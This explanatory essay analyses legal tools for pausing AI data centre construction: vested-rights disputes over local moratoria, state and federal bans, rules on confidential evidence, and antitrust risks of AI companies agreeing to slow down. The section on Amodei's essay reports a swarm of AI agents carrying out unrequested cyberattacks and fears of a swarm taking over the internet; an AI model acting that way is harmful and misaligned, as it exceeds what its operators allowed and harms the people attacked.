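In February 2025, Bristolville 25 Developer bought land in Lordstown, Ohio, for a group of data centres. Marcellus Drilling News' *Squabble Over Data Center in Lordstown Goes to Ohio Supreme Court* values the project at $3.6 billion. Bristolville sent the village a draft site plan on 20 October 2025, when the zoning still allowed data centres there. The next day an official replied that the village council was considering a ban, and two weeks later the council adopted one. In January 2026 it replaced the ban with a six-month moratorium, which it later extended to the end of the year.

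Relying on *Gibson*, Bristolville asked the Ohio Supreme Court to order the village to review the plan under the old rules. The court unanimously refused on 20 October 2026. Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026) explains that a developer in Lordstown must complete a four-step site plan review before it can apply for a zoning permit. Bristolville had taken only the first step. The court kept the application test but held that Bristolville had not yet reached the relevant application, the one for a zoning permit.

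This gives Ohio villages considerable control over timing, because they design the preliminary review and their own staff conduct it. Bristolville could hardly have finished four steps in two weeks, however well it had prepared. But if every draft plan froze the rules, a village could never pause development, since developers would submit drawings as soon as they heard of a proposed ban. Another developer, K-Nova II, has petitioned the same court over an 18-month moratorium in the village of Commercial Point, according to Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*. K-Nova wants a vote on its site plan, so the Lordstown ruling counts against the company if site plans in Commercial Point are also a preliminary step.

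Nashville officials disagreed with one another about when rights vest. DC BLOX, an Atlanta company, bought a site next to the Nashville Zoo for $23 million in July 2026 and filed for permits the same month. More than 500,000 people signed a petition against its proposed data centre. The council imposed a moratorium until 1 December, and in late July it also passed permanent rules banning large data centres within half a mile of a zoo.

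The city's zoning administrator sided with the company. According to The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026), he had received floor plans on 17 July and classified the building as a warehouse, which the old zoning allowed. He wrote that Tennessee law required the city to apply the rules in force when the company filed. Courtney Johnston, a council member, objected that a developer could then "draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and call it a site plan.

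On 3 December the Board of Zoning Appeals ruled unanimously that DC BLOX had no vested right, so the new rules apply. The Nashville Focal's *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued for the application test and the zoo's lawyer for the permit test. The board could have reached its conclusion under either test, since an incomplete filing would not meet the application test. DC BLOX, which says it is considering its next steps, generally has 60 days to ask a state court to review the decision.

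The company had less success in federal court, where it sued in August and called the moratorium "a targeted attack". In October the judge dismissed most of the case and refused a preliminary injunction. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that the company had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed. The judge left the company free to try again, and the court scheduled another hearing for 1 December.

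A ruling on another Nashville site may help DC BLOX. In that case, described in the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*, the city had refused to process a landowner's building permit application in the normal way. A federal appeals court held that the owner's takings and due process claims were ready for a judge to hear.

Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, handled a similar case differently. A developer submitted plans for a data centre before the city tightened its zoning in October 2026. The planning commission approved them 5–0 on 12 November, and its chairman said it had to apply the old ordinance (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). A Pennsylvania statute generally protects applications already on file when zoning changes.

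### Projects that already had approval

ECO TIP West planned a 750-megawatt data centre in Chatham County, North Carolina, to serve cryptocurrency mining. In February 2026 the county adopted a one-year moratorium, saying it would use the time to study the effects, look at how other places regulate data centres and draft zoning standards. The company replied that it had already spent more than $11 million in reliance on a county zoning permit, which confirmed that the data centre was a "use permitted by right".

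The company sued in April. In its complaint, Eco TIP (2026) argued that the moratorium was invalid and that the county had broken a state law on "down-zoning", which generally prevents a local government from reducing what owners may do with their land without their consent. It also argued that even if the moratorium was valid, vested rights and permit choice protected its project. The company used an expedited procedure that North Carolina offers to people harmed by a moratorium, as North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) reports.

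A state judge exempted the company from the ban in September, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. The company had asked for this exemption in case the moratorium was otherwise valid, which suggests that its zoning permit was decisive. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it came shortly before neighbouring governments had to make similar decisions. A proposed moratorium in Forsyth County, also in North Carolina, failed at the end of September after the county attorney warned of legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

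The property company Prologis has an even stronger case in Trenton, Ohio, on its own account of the facts. Trenton amended its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres, and that December it gave Prologis a zoning certificate for a 250-megawatt project. A neighbour's appeal against the site plan failed in June 2026. On 3 November, about 80% of voters approved a city charter amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts. Prologis, which says it has spent more than $42 million, sued in federal court nine days later. The city says it will defend the case.

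If these facts are correct, Prologis would pass all three tests. The size of the majority does not help the city, because voters who amend a charter are changing local law and face the same constitutional limits as a council. The residents' better argument is that the certificate was invalid, since a right usually cannot vest under an invalid permit. Their lawyers have asked the city to revoke the certificate. The residents could also argue that Prologis did not act in good faith when it spent money after the neighbour appealed, though the city kept issuing permits during that time.

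More cases like this are likely. Giella notes that on the same day, voters across the country approved 27 local measures that restrict or oppose data centres.

| Case | Stage and spending | Outcome | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill County, Texas | Rights to buy 800 acres | County rescinded the ban after two weeks | Final; settled without a ruling |
| Imperial County, California | Environmental review still to come | Court struck down the freeze for lack of evidence | County drafting a new moratorium |
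| Lordstown, Ohio | Land bought; first of four preliminary steps | Village need not review the plan | Final ruling on state law |
| DC BLOX, Nashville | $23 million for land; permit applications filed | Board found no vested right; judge dismissed most of the federal case | Pending; further challenge possible |
| Chatham County, North Carolina | Zoning permit; over $11 million spent | Judge exempted the developer | Decided by a trial court |
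| Prologis, Trenton, Ohio | Zoning certificate and permits; over $42 million spent | No ruling yet | Pending in federal court |

DC BLOX lost before the board even though it had spent about twice as much as the Chatham developer. It had spent most of its money on land and had no permit.

### State and national moratoria

A state legislature does not need delegated powers, so a statewide moratorium avoids the objection that Hill County faced. Maine's legislature passed one in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature then passed a one-year ban on permits for data centres that would draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she issued a narrower executive order, which WilmerHale describes as the first statewide moratorium. No state appears to have enacted a moratorium by statute since.

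Hochul's order suspends the issuing of discretionary environmental permits for data centres above 50 megawatts for a year while a state agency studies their effects. It affects only this stage of approval, so a developer that already has those permits can continue. Unlike this order, the federal halt on wind approvals had no end date in practice.

Some local leaders want their states to pause data centre development. On 28 October 2026, the chair of Chatham's county commissioners joined activists in asking North Carolina's governor for a statewide moratorium (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). The organisers counted Chatham as the sixth county to make the request, after Forsyth and four others. The governor would need a legal basis for such an order, and developers with vested rights could still seek exemptions.

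Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S.4214) on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House on 24 June. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026) explains that the bill would halt the construction or upgrading of data centres with a power demand of 20 megawatts or more until national safeguards are in place. Its sponsors also want to let affected communities reject projects and to end government subsidies for AI data centres. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

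Vested rights would give developers little protection against such a law. They come mostly from state law, and a valid federal statute overrides state law that conflicts with it. Developers would have to rely on the US Constitution, mainly its requirement that the government compensate owners for takings. Their claims could be very large, because the bill has no fixed end date and would stop construction as well as new permits. It could therefore halt work on half-built sites on which companies have already spent billions of dollars.

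### Why it matters whether a ban covers expansions

A moratorium on new data centres alone may not reduce total construction by much, because companies may be able to enlarge existing ones. It also gives an advantage to companies that already own a campus with spare land and a power connection. The national bill addresses this by covering upgrades too. Oldham County, Kentucky, did the same locally with an indefinite moratorium on applications to build or expand data centres. West Virginia's law against local limits on data centres protects both new construction and expansion, so counties there cannot ban either.

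Covering expansions also increases the legal risk. The owner of a working data centre may have a permit for all the planned phases, and may have built the first phase with a power line and cooling system large enough for the rest, which is good evidence of reliance. Someone who wants to build on an empty field may have no permit and few contracts. Most states let an owner continue a lawful use after the zoning changes but do not guarantee a right to enlarge it, so an owner with no approval for the next phase is in a weaker position.

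The word "upgrade" creates a separate problem because it could cover the chip replacements that operators make every few years. A ban on those would gradually make a working data centre obsolete, and a court might see that as closer to a roll-back than a pause. An authority could avoid much of this risk by defining an expansion as an increase in the site's maximum power demand. It could also exempt phases that already have permits. Lordstown's original ban exempted existing data centres and those under construction.

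Whether to exempt pending applications is a harder choice, because an exemption encourages developers to file before the ban takes effect. Oldham County removed such an exemption from its draft. A developer that had already applied to build a 100-megawatt data centre then abandoned its plans in the county, so the moratorium worked without a court ruling on it.

### The invented data centre at three dates

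Suppose the hypothetical data centre needs one main local permit, which the company receives just before it signs its equipment orders. By then it has spent $1 billion. Its right has vested if the state uses the application or permit test, but may not have vested if the state uses the reliance test, because the company spent that money before the approval. It could gain a vested right under the reliance test within weeks by signing the $9 billion of orders and starting work, although some courts give more weight to construction than to equipment that the company could resell or use elsewhere.

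A local authority in a reliance state therefore has a short period after issuing a permit in which it can still change the rules. Doing so is risky, because the company would say that the authority had singled it out, as DC BLOX does in Nashville, and the authority would have to explain what it had learned since issuing the permit.

Once the company has spent $6 billion, including $5 billion after the permit was issued, its right has almost certainly vested under any test. The $1.1 billion cost of a one-year delay gives it good reason to sue. The table assumes a valid permit and a local authority with the power to adopt moratoria.

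| Date | Money at risk if the project ends | Has the right vested? | What the local authority can do | Its main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before application | Part of the first $1 billion | No, under any test | Adopt a moratorium with an end date and write permanent rules | Weak findings or faulty procedure |
| After permit, before equipment orders | $1 billion | Yes under the application and permit tests; probably not under the reliance test | Exempt the project, or change the rules promptly in a reliance state | A vested rights claim, or a claim that it targeted one company |
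| After $6 billion is spent | Up to $15 billion | Almost certainly, under any test | Enforce the permit's conditions, limit expansions that have no permit, or negotiate and pay | An injunction and a claim for compensation |

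## Collecting and protecting confidential information

An authority that wants to stop a particular project needs evidence about it, and the company, its lenders and its suppliers hold most of that evidence. The loan agreement shows how long the company could survive a delay, and the equipment contracts show what it would still owe if the project ended. These companies have good commercial reasons to keep both secret. The government may also hold secret evidence, such as an intelligence report. Separate rules govern how the authority obtains this material, who else may see it, and what the company must see before it loses its project.

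### Getting the documents

Authorities can collect information most easily before they grant a permit, because they can refuse to consider an incomplete application. The Florida Legislature's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), for example, requires a large data centre that asks for at least 100,000 gallons of water a day to state where the water will come from and how much it will use for each purpose.

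Once the developer has its permits, the authority needs a legal power to demand documents. Many US agencies can issue administrative subpoenas. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), a court will enforce a subpoena if the agency has authority to investigate the subject and its demand is reasonably specific and relevant. The agency does not need evidence that the company has broken the law. In the UK, the National Security and Investment Act lets ministers require information from anyone, so they can demand it directly from a lender or supplier.

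The European Commission has unusually broad powers to inspect AI models, but they do not extend to the construction of data centres. The law firm CMS notes that, under draft rules for evaluating models, the Commission could require access to source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces) and hosting infrastructure. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

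A company must comply with a valid legal demand for information even if it has signed a confidentiality clause with a supplier or lender, because a private contract cannot override the law. Most commercial contracts permit any disclosure that the law requires, usually after notice to the other party, which can then ask for limits on who sees the document. These exceptions generally do not cover voluntary disclosure, so a company that hands over a supplier's price list at an official's informal request may be in breach of contract. Even a cooperative company may therefore prefer a formal demand. An industry body cannot issue a formal demand, so it needs the supplier's consent. Unlike contractual confidentiality, legal privilege generally still protects a company's communications with its lawyers about legal advice when an authority demands them.

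### How US law protects business secrets

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Violators face up to a year in prison and must be removed from their jobs. The Act does not apply to state or local officials, whose confidentiality duties come mainly from state law.

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The statute's fourth exemption allows an agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Trade Secrets Act, which courts read as covering much the same material, usually requires the agency to withhold it. If the agency decides to release a company's information anyway, the company can sue to block the release.

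The Supreme Court widened the exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received through the food stamp programme. According to Justia, the department lost in the lower courts and chose not to appeal, but a grocers' trade association took over the case and won.

Lower courts had protected a company's information only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test and held that information is confidential at least where the owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court did not decide whether information is still confidential if the government made no promise.

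Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for himself and two colleagues, would have required some genuine harm to the owner's business. He objected that the public would otherwise lose access whenever government and business both preferred secrecy. This is a risk with large projects, because an agency that wants a developer's cooperation has an incentive to promise confidentiality. People who request records can now also rely on a 2016 amendment to FOIA, which requires an agency to reasonably foresee harm to a protected interest before it withholds a record. Courts disagree about how far this restores the old test.

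The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, works under a stricter rule. Its statute exempts company filings from FOIA, so the *Argus Leader* test isn't needed. CFIUS can still disclose the filings to Congress, to allied governments for security purposes, and in legal proceedings.

If the government discloses a trade secret, it may have to compensate the owner. Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million producing safety data on its pesticides and submitted the data to the Environmental Protection Agency. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property and that disclosing it can be a taking. The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing data submitted in those years could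 require compensation. Congress then changed the statute to allow disclosure, and Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted afterwards because it had knowingly accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products.

An authority that may want to publish information should say so before collecting it, but advance notice may not be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have allowed the state to publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists, even though the companies knew about the law before they had to comply.

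### Professional secrecy in the EU

EU law is closer to Breyer's view. The EU's founding treaties forbid officials to reveal information about companies, their business relations or their costs, even after leaving office. But EU courts generally protect information only if few people know it, disclosing it could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect confidentiality, and expressly covers source code. The text published by the Future of Life Institute makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Article 78 also allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work.

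Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 allows trade secrets to weaken oversight. A company can delay oversight by disputing whether a request is strictly necessary. But the Commission's duty to keep source code confidential does not give the company a right to withhold it, and Article 78 lists effective inspections among the interests it protects.

### When officials promise developers secrecy

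Some local officials create the opposite problem by agreeing to keep quiet about projects that interest residents. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that researchers found nondisclosure agreements in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia data centre projects they surveyed. Records requests in Louisiana turned up at least 54 such agreements that elected officials had signed since early 2024 for various kinds of projects.

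One of the Louisiana projects is a $3.6 billion data centre near the small town of Boyce. At least five state senators and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed confidentiality agreements. The board approved the project on 23 April 2026 in a public meeting with little discussion, and some residents complain that they learned of it too late to stop it. Such secrecy can matter legally as well as politically, because a developer's rights may vest before opponents learn of the project.

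The head of Louisiana's economic development agency says companies would not negotiate without confidentiality agreements. Wes Cummins, chief executive of the developer, Applied Digital, says the agreements protect officials from unknowingly breaking insider trading rules, since his company is publicly traded. That is a good reason for silence before an announcement, but it does not explain why residents still could not see the project's environmental study in June, a month after the state announced the deal. Nearby West Feliciana Parish signed no such agreements for a $10 billion data centre and published the full contract on its website, along with the water and power terms.

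A promise of secrecy also cannot override a state's open-records law. In Botetourt County, Virginia, a public water utility blacked out how much water Google expected to use at a planned campus because it had promised confidentiality. The founder of a local news site sued in October 2025. *Google’s Botetourt data center campus may use 8M gallons of water daily* (JoJack, 2026) reports that a judge found in November that the figures were not proprietary. The utility published them in February, after an appeals court twice declined to pause the ruling, according to The Roanoke Rambler's *Water Authority Releases Google Data Center Records Ahead of Scheduled Contempt Hearing*. Google would need up to 2 million gallons a day at first and might later need 8 million.

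Google's lawyers supported the utility's second request for a pause. After an earlier dispute in The Dalles, Oregon, the company had said it would no longer treat water use at individual sites as a trade secret, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, whose lawyer represented the newspaper in that case. The Virginia figures were for future use, which may be why Google treats them differently. COLab's *Judges in Denver and El Paso County Order Disclosure* reports that two Colorado judges also ordered public utilities to release data centres' water records.

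If a federal agency had held Google's Virginia figures, *Argus Leader* might well have protected them, since Google kept them private and had a promise of confidentiality. Whether a figure stays confidential can therefore depend on which authority collects it.

Several governments have tried to restrict these agreements. Pennsylvania's governor banned them in August 2026 for data centre projects handled by the agencies he oversees. Florida's House removed a similar ban from the state's data centre bill, the Miami Herald reported. The Florida law still lets a company keep its plans confidential for 12 months, but data centre developers can no longer extend this by another 12 months.

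One version of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2406* (2026) would have voided data center nondisclosure agreements and let agencies revoke a developer's permit over them, while still protecting records that state law already exempts from disclosure. Senators rejected the bill 32–15 (Beach, 2026, *Data center nondisclosure bill dies in North Dakota Senate vote*).

Pima County, Arizona, has a more moderate rule. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, reports that all nondisclosure agreements there expire 90 days before the county votes on a project, when the details must become public. Companies can still negotiate for land in private, and residents have time to study the plans before the vote. The rule also helps the county, because it will need reasons it can state publicly if it refuses or pauses the project.

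### What Ralls was entitled to see

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in and near restricted airspace used by the US Navy. CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop construction in July. In September, President Obama ordered it to sell the projects within 90 days and remove everything it had put on the sites. Ralls had sent CFIUS a 25-page notice, answered questions and given a presentation, but neither CFIUS nor the president showed the company the evidence against it.

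Ralls sued under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedure before the government takes away property. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in Ralls's favour, holding that the company was entitled to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence behind it, and a chance to rebut that evidence. The meetings with CFIUS were not enough because Ralls could not address concerns that nobody had explained to it.

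The government argued that its foreign investment statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. The court replied that the statute protected the decision itself but not the procedure that led to it. The government also said that Ralls had bought the projects knowing the president might block the purchase, and could have asked for clearance first. But Ralls's rights under state law had fully vested when the purchase closed, and the court held that the risk of a later federal order did not weaken them. The property was worth about $6 million, far less than a modern data centre.

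The court also let Ralls challenge the CFIUS order that the president's order had replaced. Such an order could last at most 90 days, which is too short for a full appeal, and Ralls might face another one. An authority therefore cannot assume that courts will decline to review a short hold because it has expired.

Ralls won only a better chance to argue its case. The court did not cancel the president's order, and he could have made the same decision again after reading the company's reply. The government then handed over a large amount of unclassified evidence and claimed executive privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq. The parties settled in 2015.

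Mondaq also notes that Ralls was unusual in having completed its purchase before the review. A developer still awaiting approval may not yet own anything that a refusal would take away, so it has a weaker claim to see the evidence. In the EU, access does not depend on owning property in this way. Before the Commission fines the provider of a general-purpose AI model, it must let the provider respond to its preliminary findings. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also recognises a right of access to the file.

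### Evidence that only the judge sees

An American judge can read classified evidence without the company or its lawyers present, and *Ralls* does not give companies access to it. In the wind cases, the government refused to show its classified report even to Revolution Wind experts who had previously held security clearances, according to The New Bedford Light. The developers won anyway because BOEM had explained its orders poorly. If a case instead depends on whether turbines interfere with a particular radar, the judge may have to decide after hearing only from the government's engineers.

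The UK has a more formal procedure under the Justice and Security Act 2013, which lets a court hold a closed hearing in a civil case if open disclosure would damage national security. The company and its own lawyers must leave. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, represents the company's interests but generally cannot discuss the secret material with it. For example, the advocate can argue that the evidence justifies only a partial stop, but cannot ask the company's engineers whether that would work.

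British courts have not settled on one rule about how much the company itself must be told. In 2009 the House of Lords held that terrorism suspects under severe restrictions must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their lawyers effectively. Two years later, in *Tariq v. Home Office*, the Supreme Court held that this requirement does not apply to every civil case.

The UK Supreme Court held its first closed hearing in *Bank Mellat v. HM Treasury* (2013), about an order that cut an Iranian bank off from Britain's financial sector. It later concluded that the hearing had been unnecessary. It struck down the order, partly because the Treasury had not given the bank a chance to respond before making it. Britain and the United States reached similar results on advance notice, although a British company also has someone to argue for it in closed hearings.

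### An evidence file for the invented data centre

Suppose a federal agency has the power to hold the last $5 billion of spending on the hypothetical data centre and is deciding whether to do so. It sorts its evidence by who may see each item. The company may see "company-only" material, but the public may not. "Court-only" material goes to the judge in private. "Never-shared" material stays inside the government, so the agency cannot use it to justify the hold.

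| Item | Category | What goes wrong if the agency misfiles it |
|---|---|---|
| Site plan and maximum power and water demand | Public | If the agency withholds it, residents sue for the records and distrust the decision |
| Loan agreement | Company-only | If the agency publishes it, suppliers and rivals learn how long the company can survive a delay |
| Prices in the $9 billion of equipment orders | Company-only | If the agency publishes them after promising secrecy, it may owe compensation |
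| Unclassified assessment of the project's risks | Company-only | If only the judge sees it, the company can win under *Ralls* |
| A rival's building schedule, used for comparison | Court-only | If the company sees it, the agency has passed one competitor's plans to another |
| Classified threat report | Court-only | If the agency publishes it, it may expose intelligence methods; if it withholds it from the judge, the hold may lack support |
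| Name of an intelligence source | Never-shared | If the hold depends on it, the judge cannot check the agency's reasons |
| Advice from the agency's lawyers | Never-shared | If the agency discloses it, it may lose legal privilege |

The categories are flexible. A judge may let the company's outside lawyers read the rival's schedule if they promise not to show it to their client. Compensation for publishing the equipment prices would be far below $9 billion, because it would cover only the secret's value.

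The risk assessment is the easiest document to put in the wrong category. Suppose the agency marks the whole document court-only because one paragraph is classified. The company sues, and the judge orders the agency to release the rest and consider the company's reply, a process that takes 60 days. If the hold stays in place meanwhile, as the president's order did in *Ralls*, the agency's mistake costs the company $180 million. If the judge lifts the hold, the company can commit its last $5 billion during those 60 days, and the agency loses the chance to prevent that spending. The agency could have avoided both outcomes by removing the classified paragraph and giving the company the rest at the start.

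If a company's loan agreement puts it in default after 60 days without construction, a supplier that learns this can demand better terms as the deadline approaches. The agency cannot make a document secret again once it is published, so when it is unsure about a company's commercial papers, it should restrict access first and review the decision soon afterwards.

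## Getting competing companies to stop together

An order that stops one AI data centre leaves the owner's rivals free to keep building, and a company that stops voluntarily may lose customers to rivals that carry on. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked every AI laboratory to pause its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that no laboratory paused. None could be confident that the others would follow.

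A binding agreement would give each company confidence that its competitors would stop too. But competition law is especially harsh on agreements between competitors to produce less or to delay production.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Since almost every contract restrains trade a little, courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A court therefore has to decide whether separate businesses made an agreement and, if so, whether it restrained trade unreasonably.

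Companies can make an agreement without signing anything or meeting in secret. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded that they restrict how other cinemas showed their films. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that accepting an invitation to join a plan can be enough for a conspiracy if the plan would necessarily restrain trade and each company knows the others have been invited.

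Companies that do the same thing for separate reasons do not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued the regional telephone companies for staying out of one another's territories. The Court dismissed the case because each company had good reasons to stay in its own territory and the customers had alleged no facts suggesting an agreement.

Courts condemn some types of agreement outright, or "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. The companies cannot defend themselves by showing that their prices were fair or their motives good. Most other agreements fall under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, such as by making a new product possible. If they do, the plaintiff can still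 win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

The choice between these methods often decides the case, because many plaintiffs cannot prove harm under the rule of reason. A court may decline to condemn an output limit outright if the companies need some cooperation to offer their product at all. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist without agreed rules, but it still ruled against the NCAA.

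If the agreement violates antitrust law, private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and each company that joined is liable for the whole amount. The Justice Department can also prosecute individuals, who face up to ten years in prison.

### Why safety is a difficult defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so companies that think competition is too dangerous in their industry have to take that argument to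 Congress.

The ruling applies under the rule of reason as well as under the outright ban. Companies can defend an agreement by arguing that it improves competition, for example by helping buyers compare products, but not by arguing that reducing competition makes the world safer, which is the main reason for an AI pause.

Courts also have grounds to distrust companies that agree to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting to this. Competition would probably have made cars cleaner sooner.

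Felstead sees some merit in the argument that AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from these companies. A court might look more favorably on a monitored pause that only a failed safety test can trigger. But the society also said it was protecting third parties, such as people who would use a badly designed bridge. Only a bold trial judge would distinguish the case on that ground, and a company's lawyers could hardly rely on getting one.

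### From an essay to a lawsuit

By June 2026 Anthropic had said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Its chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

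Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so on its own. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging". He wrote that the government did not have to join the companies' talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

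Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to the complaint described in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, Chris Lehane, who runs policy at OpenAI, confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes this sequence as central to the case that followed.

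On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

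Every fact in the complaint comes from a press report or an executive's public statement, not from leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, which closely resembles the reasoning in *Interstate Circuit*. They do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake, and they say they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

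The complaint treats the companies' request for a waiver as evidence that they knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. The request is weak evidence, because a company may want legal certainty about conduct it believes is lawful. If courts accepted the inference, companies would have a reason not to ask the government before acting.

No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

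### How the companies could defend themselves

The companies' best defence is that they did not agree on anything definite. Amodei's essay does not set a speed limit, a start date or a penalty for companies that do not comply. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Executives who praise a proposal have not necessarily promised to carry it out, and each company has its own reasons to want safer models. *Twombly* allows a judge to dismiss the case early if the statements are as consistent with independent action as with an agreement.

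Lehane's remark is the main problem for this defence because it suggests that the companies talked in private as well as in public. Cooperation on safety testing could be innocent. But if the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs can demand the emails and notes from those weeks, which could show whether anyone discussed release dates.

The companies can also argue that calls for federal rules are lobbying, which the antitrust laws generally do not restrict. This defense would protect much of what Altman said about a federal framework, but not a private arrangement to slow down in the meantime.

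To win damages, the subscribers would also have to show how much better their AI models would have been without the alleged agreement, and courts reject damages that rest on speculation. Amodei himself expected progress to "still seem fast". An injunction is easier to obtain in this respect because it requires only a threat of harm.

The plaintiffs will probably struggle to prove an agreement from the public statements alone. But if the companies later adopt specific limits, they will supply much of the evidence the complaint lacks.

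### Four ways to pause

Suppose the company building the hypothetical data centre has three competitors with similar projects, and a 90-day hold on new spending would cost each of the four companies $270 million.

The company can pause alone. Section 1 does not apply because there is no agreement, although the directors must be able to justify the loss (covered in the section on directors). But the three competitors can keep building, and the company may lose its place in the market.

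A company can also pause after a public call, and its competitors may do the same. This is lawful if each company decides for itself, even if all four companies have read the same essay. The legal risk depends on how they word their announcements. "We will pause for 90 days because our model failed a safety test" describes the company's own decision. "We will pause if the others do" invites a reply, and a reply may complete an agreement. Anthropic's statement in June was closer to this conditional kind, which is also more likely to persuade competitors to stop.

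In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which outsiders or developers test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, which pause work on similar models. They resume after dealing with the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. Felstead thinks the scheme raises little legal concern if developers decide for themselves to pause under public pressure. A formal, signed agreement would make the pause more reliable, but he thinks it risks outright condemnation as an output limit.

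He finds it easier to defend a version in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would stop another's work. Competitors that join a scheme knowing it depends on the others joining may have agreed with one another, as the distributors did in *Interstate Circuit*. The terms that would make any version effective, such as inspections and penalties, are also good evidence of an agreement.

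A company could easily owe more in damages than it lost by pausing. If the four companies signed an agreement and customers proved that the agreement had cost them $200 million, the damages would be tripled to $600 million. A court could make any one of the four pay all of it, which is more than twice what that company lost by pausing.

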